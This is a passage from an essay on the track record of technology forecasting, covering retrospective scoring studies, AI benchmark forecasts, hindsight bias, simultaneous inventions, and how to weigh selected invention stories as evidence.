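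Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were easy to see in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their inventions kept the trends going.

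That explanation is incomplete, because other fields also had visible trends in 1967. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who had extended the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Extending a trend works if the trend lasts, and a forecaster in 1967 still had to judge which one would last.

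Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They separately listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a probability of more than 83 per cent. He admits this is hard to imagine, given how radical some items were.

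The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, gives an idea of how much that confidence hurt accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave each item 90 per cent. The 45 that came true would each score (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, the other 55 would each score 0.9² = 0.81, and the average would be 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. In computing and communication, where 80 per cent came true, the same confidence gives 0.17, which is better than 0.25.

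### The Tauri Group's studies

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became part of the analytics company Bryce, checked a far larger sample for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the 2012 report by Carie Mullins. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess. They could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

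That report extended an earlier round of 310 verified forecasts, which Fye and colleagues (2013) published in a journal, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. In the journal version, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

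The drop in accuracy for longer forecasts is more serious than it looks, because the rule allows them a larger error. A two-year forecast has to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast can be six years out in either direction.

Fye and colleagues also found that expert panels produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods came closest to the actual date. AT&T's Picturephone planners fit this pattern, since they correctly predicted that people would make video calls but were off by decades about when. Events in the same sample were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. This doesn't support Bill Gates's rule of thumb, quoted by Cuéllar and colleagues, that innovation takes longer than many people expect.

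In 2018 the foundation then called Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up study limited to long-range forecasts, including ones about population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. She used the same 30 per cent rule, and again found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that errors were equally likely in both directions. But forecasts over every time frame beat an uninformed guess, and those for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. Fye and colleagues had concluded that long-range technology forecasts did worse than guessing. The two studies may differ because they covered different subjects, since population changes more steadily than technology.

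Comparisons with random guessing need care because the result depends on the range of years the guesses are drawn from. If the success window is six years wide, a guess drawn from the next 20 years will land in it about 30 per cent of the time, and a guess drawn from the next 60 years only about 10 per cent. Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned the follow-up, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he doesn't find the random-guess models in either study convincing.

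The samples are also incomplete, because Mullins could verify only about half of the assessable forecasts in 2012 and 57 per cent in 2018. The unverified forecasts could contain more failures than the verified ones, since an innovation that never arrived may leave no records. If half the forecasts were verified and 40 per cent of those succeeded, the success rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

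### Military forecasts

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 or, in a few cases, 2025. The forecasts came from five sets of writings of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Kott and Perconti judged the overall accuracy "quite high". As in Albright's study, forecasts about handling information did much better than forecasts about physical effects.

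Their rule for success is easier to meet than Fye's. They counted a technology as available if a complete system had passed its tests, if somebody was selling it, or if any force anywhere was using it, even experimentally. A robot scout vehicle would count if one worked, even if it barely changed warfare. The rule is sensible for deciding which research to fund, but it leaves out the size of a technology's effects, which is most of what the argument from unforeseen inventions is about.

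The assessors also had to interpret a good deal. One forecast was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. The American Osprey has tilting rotors but mainly carries troops and supplies. In the sample of marks that Kott and Perconti print, most assessors gave the forecast half a mark and one gave it nothing. Kott and Perconti also rewrote forecasts such as "possible, if research succeeds" as flat statements that the technology would be available. This helped forecasters whose cautious guesses came true and hurt those whose guesses didn't.

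A commentary in War on the Rocks uses research of this kind to argue that the future of military technology isn't unknowable. It opens with a familiar list of laughable predictions, including the claim, probably misattributed to Thomas Watson, that there was a world market for five computers.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb Research to score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Arb judged about 44 per cent of Asimov's predictions correct, 47 per cent of Clarke's and 24 per cent of Heinlein's. In his article *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, Karnofsky argued that getting nearly half right is respectable for people who were often predicting casually and decades ahead, and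 that the record doesn't show long-range prediction to be hopeless.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about professional futurists. To avoid choosing people he already thought were bad, he took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent, and found several others' predictions too vague to score. He then added people he remembered as having good records, a choice he warns was biased. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about the software industry, scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

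The widest disagreement is over Kurzweil. His supporters claim that 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86 per cent in total. Luu checked the list they cite and got 7 per cent. Hines reports 78 per cent for Kurzweil, which matches the 115 alone. He puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 per cent, but adds that rereading Albright cast doubt on these scores.

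Luu gives life expectancy as an example of Kurzweil's errors. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not speeding up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date to 2029, 18 years later than he first forecast.

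### Why the scores differ

When a forecast is vague, its score depends heavily on how the scorer interprets it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true early in that period if wide access means thousands of people, but it was off by decades if it means billions. Both scores are defensible, and a scorer who knows that the internet arrived will be tempted to read it into the forecast.

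Easy predictions raise a score without showing any skill. Caplan's perfect record reflects careful betting, and someone could match it by predicting every year that the British monarchy will survive the year. Comparing the forecaster with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, corrects for this. Such a comparison is rarely possible for old forecasts because nobody ran a poll at the time.

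Kott and Perconti describe a case that allows a rough comparison. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care, predicting that nine would happen within 30 years and nine wouldn't. Thirteen predictions (72 per cent) were right. If every scenario had had an even chance of happening, a person tossing coins would have done at least as well about 5 per cent of the time. The result is mildly impressive, but some of the scenarios may have been much easier to predict than a coin toss.

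Hardly any long-range forecasters gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but badly if they gave each 90 per cent, as Kahn and Wiener apparently did. Muehlhauser found no large, varied collection of forecasts for ten years or more that avoided all these faults. He adds that the people behind the most famous exercises never seem to have checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

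The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work comes nearest to an exception. From the late 1980s he asked experts on world politics for probabilities on precisely worded questions, some of them looking 25 years ahead. He and his colleagues reviewed the long-range answers in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods. A short-range record may therefore help show whose long-range forecasts deserve attention, at least in politics.

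All of these percentages also measure something different from what the gas story is about. Albright counted how many of the forecast innovations had happened, while someone who tells the gas story wants to know how many of the important innovations that happened had been forecast. Suppose forecasters name 100 innovations and 45 arrive, along with 155 equally important ones that nobody named. The forecasters were right about 45 per cent of their list, but foresaw only 45 of the 200 important innovations, or about 22 per cent. Scoring a list of forecasts can't count unforeseen uses, because they are never on the list. The count of new uses for drugs by Andriani and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much of what happened was foreseen.

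### Forecasts about AI that have come due

In a famous early forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later, in 1997. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used a better method for their 1995 textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached Kasparov's level in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) counts Russell and Norvig's forecast as an exception among mostly poor ones, and suggests that the others failed because they had vaguer targets, such as machine intelligence in general. But Russell and Norvig were also predicting only two years ahead, compared with Simon and Newell's ten.

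More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by the following June. The forecasters expected 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best system scored 50 per cent. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, they expected 57 per cent and the result was nearly 68. Their forecast was slightly too low for recognising actions in videos. It was too high for classifying pictures altered to fool the system, where they expected 70 per cent and the result was 67.

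In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first scores from its 2022 forecasting tournament, and they showed a similar pattern. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

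The specialists did better on AI, but both groups erred in the same direction. There were only four questions, and they are closely related. A general advance in language models raises the scores on all of them, so a forecaster who misses the advance will get several questions wrong for the same reason.

Forecasts about products and money have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to work as driverless taxis by the next year, but none could. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose publisher scores its own predictions, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off after 2024, but it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The report also wrongly predicted a breakthrough video game built around generative AI. One correct prediction was that a major machine-learning conference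 or workshop would accept a paper generated by AI. A workshop accepted one, but workshops are usually easier to get into than conferences, so the prediction would probably have failed without the words "or workshop".

A strict deadline can also make a good forecast look bad. In 2023 the same publisher predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this as a miss, though the prediction later came true. State of AI Report's *Predictions* defends the mark on the grounds that a forecast has to be capable of being wrong about timing. That seems right as a rule for scoring, but a reader would have learned more about where spending was heading from this miss than from many of the hits.

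On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. Brooks (2019) explains in *Predictions Scorecard* that he leaves the original text unchanged, including typing errors, and adds a column of updates every January. Readers can compare the old wording with the new comments, so he can't quietly reinterpret what he said.

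None of this settles when much more capable AI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Such large revisions suggest that many researchers thought they had been expecting too little progress, which agrees with the scores on tests. But these are changes of opinion, and the new dates could be wrong too. The two questions also sound similar, yet their new dates are 69 years apart, which is another reason not to rely heavily on either.

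### How to score old forecasts

Anyone can score a small set of forecasts in an afternoon, but it's important to fix the sample and the scoring rules before looking up the answers. A good sample is every forecast in one document, or every tenth if there are too many. The eight forecasts here come from Muehlhauser's two articles and are only for practice, so their totals don't measure anybody's skill.

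It helps to score each forecast under two rules. The strict rule used here requires the most natural reading of the forecast to be true by the stated year. The lenient rule accepts any reasonable reading and allows the event to be late by up to 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon.

| Forecast, with the year it was made | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites broadcast directly to homes by 2000 (1967) | Services began in the 1980s | Hit | Hit |
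| Pervasive business use of computers by 2000 (1967) | It happened | Hit | Hit |
| Human hibernation for months or years by 2000 (1967) | Nobody has achieved it | Miss | Miss |
| Nuclear explosives used for excavation and mining, or for other peaceful purposes, by 2000 (1967) | The Soviet Union set off more than 100 between 1965 and 1988, then stopped | Miss | Hit |
| Carbon dioxide in the air reaches 380 parts per million by 2000 (1972) | About 370 in 2000, and 380 in about 2005 | Miss | Hit |
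| US cars average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 (1977) | About 28 for new cars, about 22 for all cars on the road | Miss | Hit |
| World population reaches 6.35 billion in 2000 (1980) | About 6.1 billion in 2000, and 6.35 billion two or three years later | Miss | Hit |
| Power capacity in the European Economic Community grows from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000 (1967) | About 125,000, even in the larger European Union | Miss | Miss |

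The score is two out of eight (25 per cent) under the strict rule and six out of eight (75 per cent) under the lenient rule, based on the same facts. Anyone who publishes only one of these figures should say which rule they used. Ideally, a second person should also mark the forecasts without seeing the first set of marks.

Several rows needed a judgement that the scorer should write down. The European forecast doesn't mention nuclear power, but 3,700 megawatts is far too little to be the whole Community's capacity in 1970, so the figure must refer to nuclear stations. Albright's judges rated the prediction about nuclear explosives among the four worst on Kahn and Wiener's list, and the explosives did fail as an industry. But the prediction was only that they would be used, and the Soviet Union had started using them before the book came out.

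The last step is to compare the forecasts with simply extending the trend. The population forecast was based on growth of about 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the mid-1970s rate, so it added little to what anyone could have got that way. The carbon dioxide forecast is more impressive than its strict mark suggests. A straight line through the measurements from 1959 to 1972 would have given about 352 parts per million for 2000, which is 18 too low, while the forecast was 10 too high.

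## Correcting for hindsight and for the choice of story

A story about how one invention led to another can mislead even when every step is true. The storyteller chose it for its outcome, the audience already knows that outcome, and the indirect route makes the outcome look like an accident. Each of these problems distorts the lesson differently and needs its own correction.

### Starting from the ending

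Burke works backwards from modern technologies, so he finds only devices that contributed to them. He includes Volta's pistol because it contributed to the car. Many other eighteenth-century devices entertained lecture audiences but led to little, and he would not find them this way.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when someone picks cases for a feature that matters to the conclusion. Suppose inventors made 1,000 electrical toys in the 1770s and five of them eventually led to something important. A toy's chance of leading to something important would be 0.5 per cent. If inventors had made only ten toys, including the same five, the chance would be 50 per cent. A storyteller would tell the same five true stories in both cases. The stories leave out the toys that failed, so we can't work out the chance from them.

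### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two groups of American researchers used a rule to trace inventions back to their origins, instead of choosing the most surprising links. They wanted to know whether basic research, done to understand something rather than to solve a practical problem, leads to useful inventions, and they reached opposite answers.

The Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and started Project Hindsight to find out what it had got for the money. Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel in charge, describes the method in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for knowledge that had not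 gone into earlier equipment of the same kind, then traced it back by asking each person where they got it until they reached whoever had the idea first. They called each new idea, together with the work that tested it, an "event".

The teams documented 710 events, which Isenson thought was between a third and a half of those they could have found. He classed 91 per cent of the documented events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Most of the science events came from research done for a purpose. Sherwin and Isenson (1967) reported in *Science* that only 0.3 per cent of events, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science.

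The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them). *TRACES* identified 341 events in the development of these innovations and classed about 70 per cent of them as "nonmission" research, which had no application in view.

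| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers traced | 20 pieces of military equipment | Five mainly civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| How far back they looked | Mostly to 1945, or 1935 for science | To the 1850s |
| Share from research with no application in view | 0.3 per cent | About 70 per cent |
| Who paid | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |

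Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each group looked. In TRACES, the number of nonmission events peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Project Hindsight's teams mostly looked back no further than 1945, less than 20 years before much of the equipment they studied, so they would have missed most of that peak. Isenson's own data also show that research somebody had asked for typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or longer.

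The groups also traced different kinds of technology. Project Hindsight's teams preferred equipment with a comparable predecessor and counted only what was new, so they mostly studied improvements. An improvement such as a better torpedo needs less new science than a new kind of instrument such as the first electron microscope.

Both groups also gave every event equal weight. Isenson defended this with the example of a missile's guidance computer, which needs transistors but would be useless if its other components were still large and leaky. The example shows that each part was necessary, but some parts are much easier to replace than others. Counting the transistor as one event among 710 makes the physics behind it look minor.

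Careless work probably doesn't explain the disagreement. As a check, two of Isenson's teams separately studied the same torpedo. One team investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's events. The lists agreed on who had paid for the research and who had done it. So people following the same rule got similar answers. But the choice of rule largely determined the answer, and each organisation used a rule that gave a result that suited the organisation.

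Neither study can show how often basic research succeeds, because both started from successes. Isenson admitted that he had no control group and had not investigated failures, which he found very hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but its development produced a great deal of useful technology. Isenson still suggested that the Department might make its budget for science about a tenth of its budget for weapons technology, partly because science had produced 9 per cent of the events. The 9 per cent figure doesn't support that ratio unless we also know how much research of each kind led nowhere. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew lessons from a later set of studies in the same tradition. These covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which the Army had adopted.

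Surviving records also affected what the teams found. The team that studied the Minuteman missile reported that companies were happy to supply evidence of their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the relevant staff and had less reason to help. Tracing an invention through patents and company archives will produce a similar bias towards firms that kept their papers.

For most of the equipment, Project Hindsight found roughly 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945, and almost never found one event, or a few, that accounted for much of the improvement. Even after settling on an ending, a storyteller can connect these contributions into many different chains, and will naturally choose the most surprising one.

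### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints them.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words about an unfamiliar event. One passage described an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had happened. The sentence gave a different outcome to each group, so three of these groups were given false information.

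Students who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all 24, people who had been told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who had not been told an outcome. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

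People are sometimes right to raise their estimate of an outcome's probability after learning that it happened, because the outcome can teach them something about the situation. But that can't justify these results, since students raised their estimates for whichever outcome they were told had happened, even when it was false. For the Gurkha war, the probabilities that the four groups gave to their own reported outcomes add up to 171 per cent.

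The outcome students were told also affected which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the passage stated that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who weren't told the outcome rated its relevance 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those told that the British had won rated it 5.8, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Telling people to ignore an outcome they already know doesn't help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher average probability than students who hadn't been told it did, and the average difference was 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of others who didn't. They gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 14 of 16 cases, by an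 average of 8.7 points.

Fischhoff suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways things could have gone. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which makes the wrong turnings near the entrance hard to see. Burke's method hides the alternatives in the same way.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found the bias, while Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Fischhoff's original result does not replicate well. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on the original passages, because in 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies, which used many different tasks, and found a modest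 average effect. The bias is probably real, though Fischhoff's figures may not be a good guide to its size.

Hindsight bias works against anyone telling the gas story, because it makes the engine look easier to foresee than it was. A modern reader of Ingen-Housz's description of the Amsterdam gas pistol immediately notices the parts of an engine, but the spectators in 1777 were watching a gun and had no reason to pick those parts out.

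So hindsight makes each surprise look smaller, while the storyteller's choice of cases makes surprises look more common. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because the first affects how hard an outcome seems to have been to foresee and the second affects how often such outcomes seem to occur. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, people who see no surprises in the past could face a future full of them, because they underestimate how much they still have to learn.

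Thinking about other possible outcomes seems to reduce the bias. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less of it when they had to consider how research could have turned out differently. Someone studying the gas pistol could write down what else a reader in 1780 might have expected from it, such as a gun that needs no powder or a signal that works over a wire. Giving the original documents to someone who doesn't know the outcome is even better, though this is impossible with the car or the telephone and can work only with obscure inventions.

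### Does a winding path make the result an accident?

Burke traces the car back through a cold spell in the thirteenth century, an ironmaker's brother-in-law and a letter to Como. His account shows only how people came to build cars, though a listener could easily conclude that there would be no cars if any one of these had been missing. The engines that ran on flame ignition suggest that people might have got there another way.

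The best evidence about other ways an invention could have come about is from multiples, which are inventions or discoveries made independently by several people at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had been ill that winter, the world would probably still have had a telephone that year.

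In 1961 Robert Merton argued that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, are the normal case in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton thought many discoveries with only one discoverer would have become multiples if other scientists hadn't read about the result and stopped work. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because a discovery with one discoverer no longer counts against it.

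The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology in 2012 in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the steam engine, the light bulb and the aeroplane, and concluded that nearly every important invention was made by two or more teams at about the same time. Many of the exceptions began with an accident.

The usual objection is that many of these multiples were not the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a general type of invention with particular examples of it. Their list includes the telegraph, but the British telegraph of 1837 used needles that pointed to letters, while Samuel Morse's made marks on a strip of paper. John Howells and Ron Katznelson criticised Lemley's cases on similar grounds. Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison both made electric lamps with carbon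 inside a glass bulb around 1879. Swan's early lamps used a thick, low-resistance carbon rod that needed a large current and therefore thick, expensive copper wires. Edison's thin filament had high resistance and needed much less current, so he could afford to light a whole district from one power station.

How much this objection matters depends on the question. Swan's lamp can count as the same invention if the question is whether people would have had electric light without Edison, but not if the question is when cities would have had it, because the difference in resistance affected the cost of the whole system.

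The lists also have a selection effect. Ogburn and Thomas collected multiples, so their list can't show what share of all inventions are multiples. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 how misleading this could be. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three men in 61 and four or more in about 19. Merton's list is similar, with 179, 51 and 34, though it has more of the large groups. But in Price's example, another 368 apples have only one man reaching for them, and the remaining 368 have none. So a list like Merton's could come from a world in which most discoveries have a single discoverer and more than a third of the possible ones have not yet been made.

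Multiples are therefore good reason to doubt that an invention depended on one person or one lucky meeting, but they don't show that inventions in general are inevitable. They are also weak evidence of how an invention will later be used, since even Gray thought the telephone was a toy.

### Weighing a chain as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a chain should change anyone's mind. In its simplest form:

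posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the odds.

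The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose we live in either a sudden world, where one technology in five jumps far ahead of its earlier trend, or a gradual world, where one in 20 does. Someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 per cent) that we live in the sudden world, and then hears the gas story.

To be generous to the storyteller, suppose that surprising chains start from 3 per cent of old devices in the sudden world and 1 per cent in the gradual world. If the storyteller had picked one device at random and found such a chain, the likelihood ratio would be 3. The odds of the sudden world would rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent.

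But storytellers search until they find a good story. If they can search 100 devices, the chance of finding at least one surprising chain is 95 per cent in the sudden world and 63 per cent in the gradual one, so the ratio falls to 1.5. With 1,000 devices, they are almost certain to find one in either world, so the ratio is practically 1 and the listener should stay at 20 per cent. This also helps to explain why people on both sides of the argument can tell the same story, since each side would have found it whether or not its view was right.

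A sample drawn by a rule is different, because it could have come out another way. Suppose someone picks 20 technologies at random and finds that three of them jumped. The likelihood ratio is the probability of three jumps in 20 when each has a 20 per cent chance, divided by the same probability when each has a 5 per cent chance:

(0.20 ÷ 0.05)³ × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)¹⁷ ≈ 3.4

That raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.86, or a probability of 46 per cent. Other results would have led to very different conclusions:

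| Jumps in 20 technologies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the sudden world, starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | Under 1 per cent |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4 per cent |
| 2 | 0.73 | 15 per cent |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46 per cent |
| 4 | 16 | 80 per cent |

This calculation works only if the sample is fair. Suppose that the 20 technologies came from a book of famous inventions, and that a technology that jumps is four times as likely to become famous. About 17 per cent of the technologies in the book would have jumped in the gradual world, and 50 per cent in the sudden world. Three jumps in 20 is close to what we would expect in the gradual world, and the likelihood ratio is now about 200 to 1 in its favour. Someone who treated the book as a random sample would wrongly take the same three jumps as evidence for the sudden world.

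Even a fair sample only shows how common jumps are in general. In this example, the probability that the next technology will jump rises from 8 per cent to about 12 per cent, because most technologies don't jump even in the sudden world. A jump in a trend is also much less than sudden radical change, since a machine can suddenly become far better and still take decades to spread. The cases also have to be independent. If all three jumps came from the same improvement in computer chips, they should count for much less than three independent jumps.

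### Drawing a fair sample

Anyone with access to a good library can draw a fairer sample than a storyteller's. As with scoring old forecasts, they should decide how to choose the sample before looking at what happened.

1. **Define what to count.** Decide what makes a later use important, or how many years of progress make a jump, and write it down.
2. **Find an old list.** It should come from the time of the inventions, so that whoever compiled it couldn't know how they would turn out. Patent registers, exhibition catalogues and regulators' lists of approvals all work. The catalogue of the Great Exhibition, held in London in 1851, covers more than 13,000 exhibitors.
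3. **Pick cases by a fixed rule.** Use random numbers or take every hundredth entry, and keep the boring ones.
4. **Trace each case forwards for the same length of time.** Fifty years is reasonable for nineteenth-century inventions. Without a fixed period, older inventions will seem more fertile because they have had longer to find new uses, as thalidomide did in the study of drugs.
5. **Separate the evidence from the ending.** One person can collect what people wrote about each invention in its first few years and pass it, without the outcome, to somebody else, who writes down which uses seem likely. A third person can then compare the answers with what happened.
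6. **Report the cases that disappeared.** If the records run out for eight of 40 inventions, give the result twice, once as if all eight had succeeded and once as if none had.

Most patents are for small improvements, so a random sample of 20 may not include anything important. A list of inventions that experts of the time thought promising will have a larger share of important ones, but it will leave out devices that everyone dismissed, which are the ones the argument from unforeseen inventions is about. Volta's pistol, for example, might not have made such a list. One solution is to draw half the sample from patents and half from the experts' list, and report the results separately.

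A sample of 20 is also very small. If three of the 20 technologies jump, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3 to 38 per cent, which includes the shares in both the gradual and the sudden world in the example. If 30 of 200 jump, the interval runs from about 10 to 21 per cent, which excludes the share in the gradual world. Spending an hour on each of 200 inventions is therefore usually better than spending ten hours on each of 20.

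## When the history is used to argue for sudden change

People who expect AI to bring sudden radical change draw three arguments from the history of invention. The most popular is that experts' denials count for little, since experts have often denied things that were about to happen. A more abstract argument is that anyone who rules out a technology has to rule out every way of making it, including ways nobody has thought of. The boldest is that people can foresee what technology will achieve even when they can't foresee how.

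### Experts who said no

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the classic collection of mistaken denials in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in two chapters both titled "Hazards of Prophecy". He called it a failure of nerve when someone has all the facts needed to see that a thing is possible but won't accept the conclusion. His example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people far through the air. He called it a failure of imagination when the crucial fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for it. Clarke's first law follows from such cases: a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong.

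Clarke also wrongly listed nuclear energy among the inventions that had surprised everyone. Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, a transcript of tapes the physicist Leo Szilard made late in life, describes a novel that H. G. Wells wrote in 1913. In the novel, industry runs on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956.

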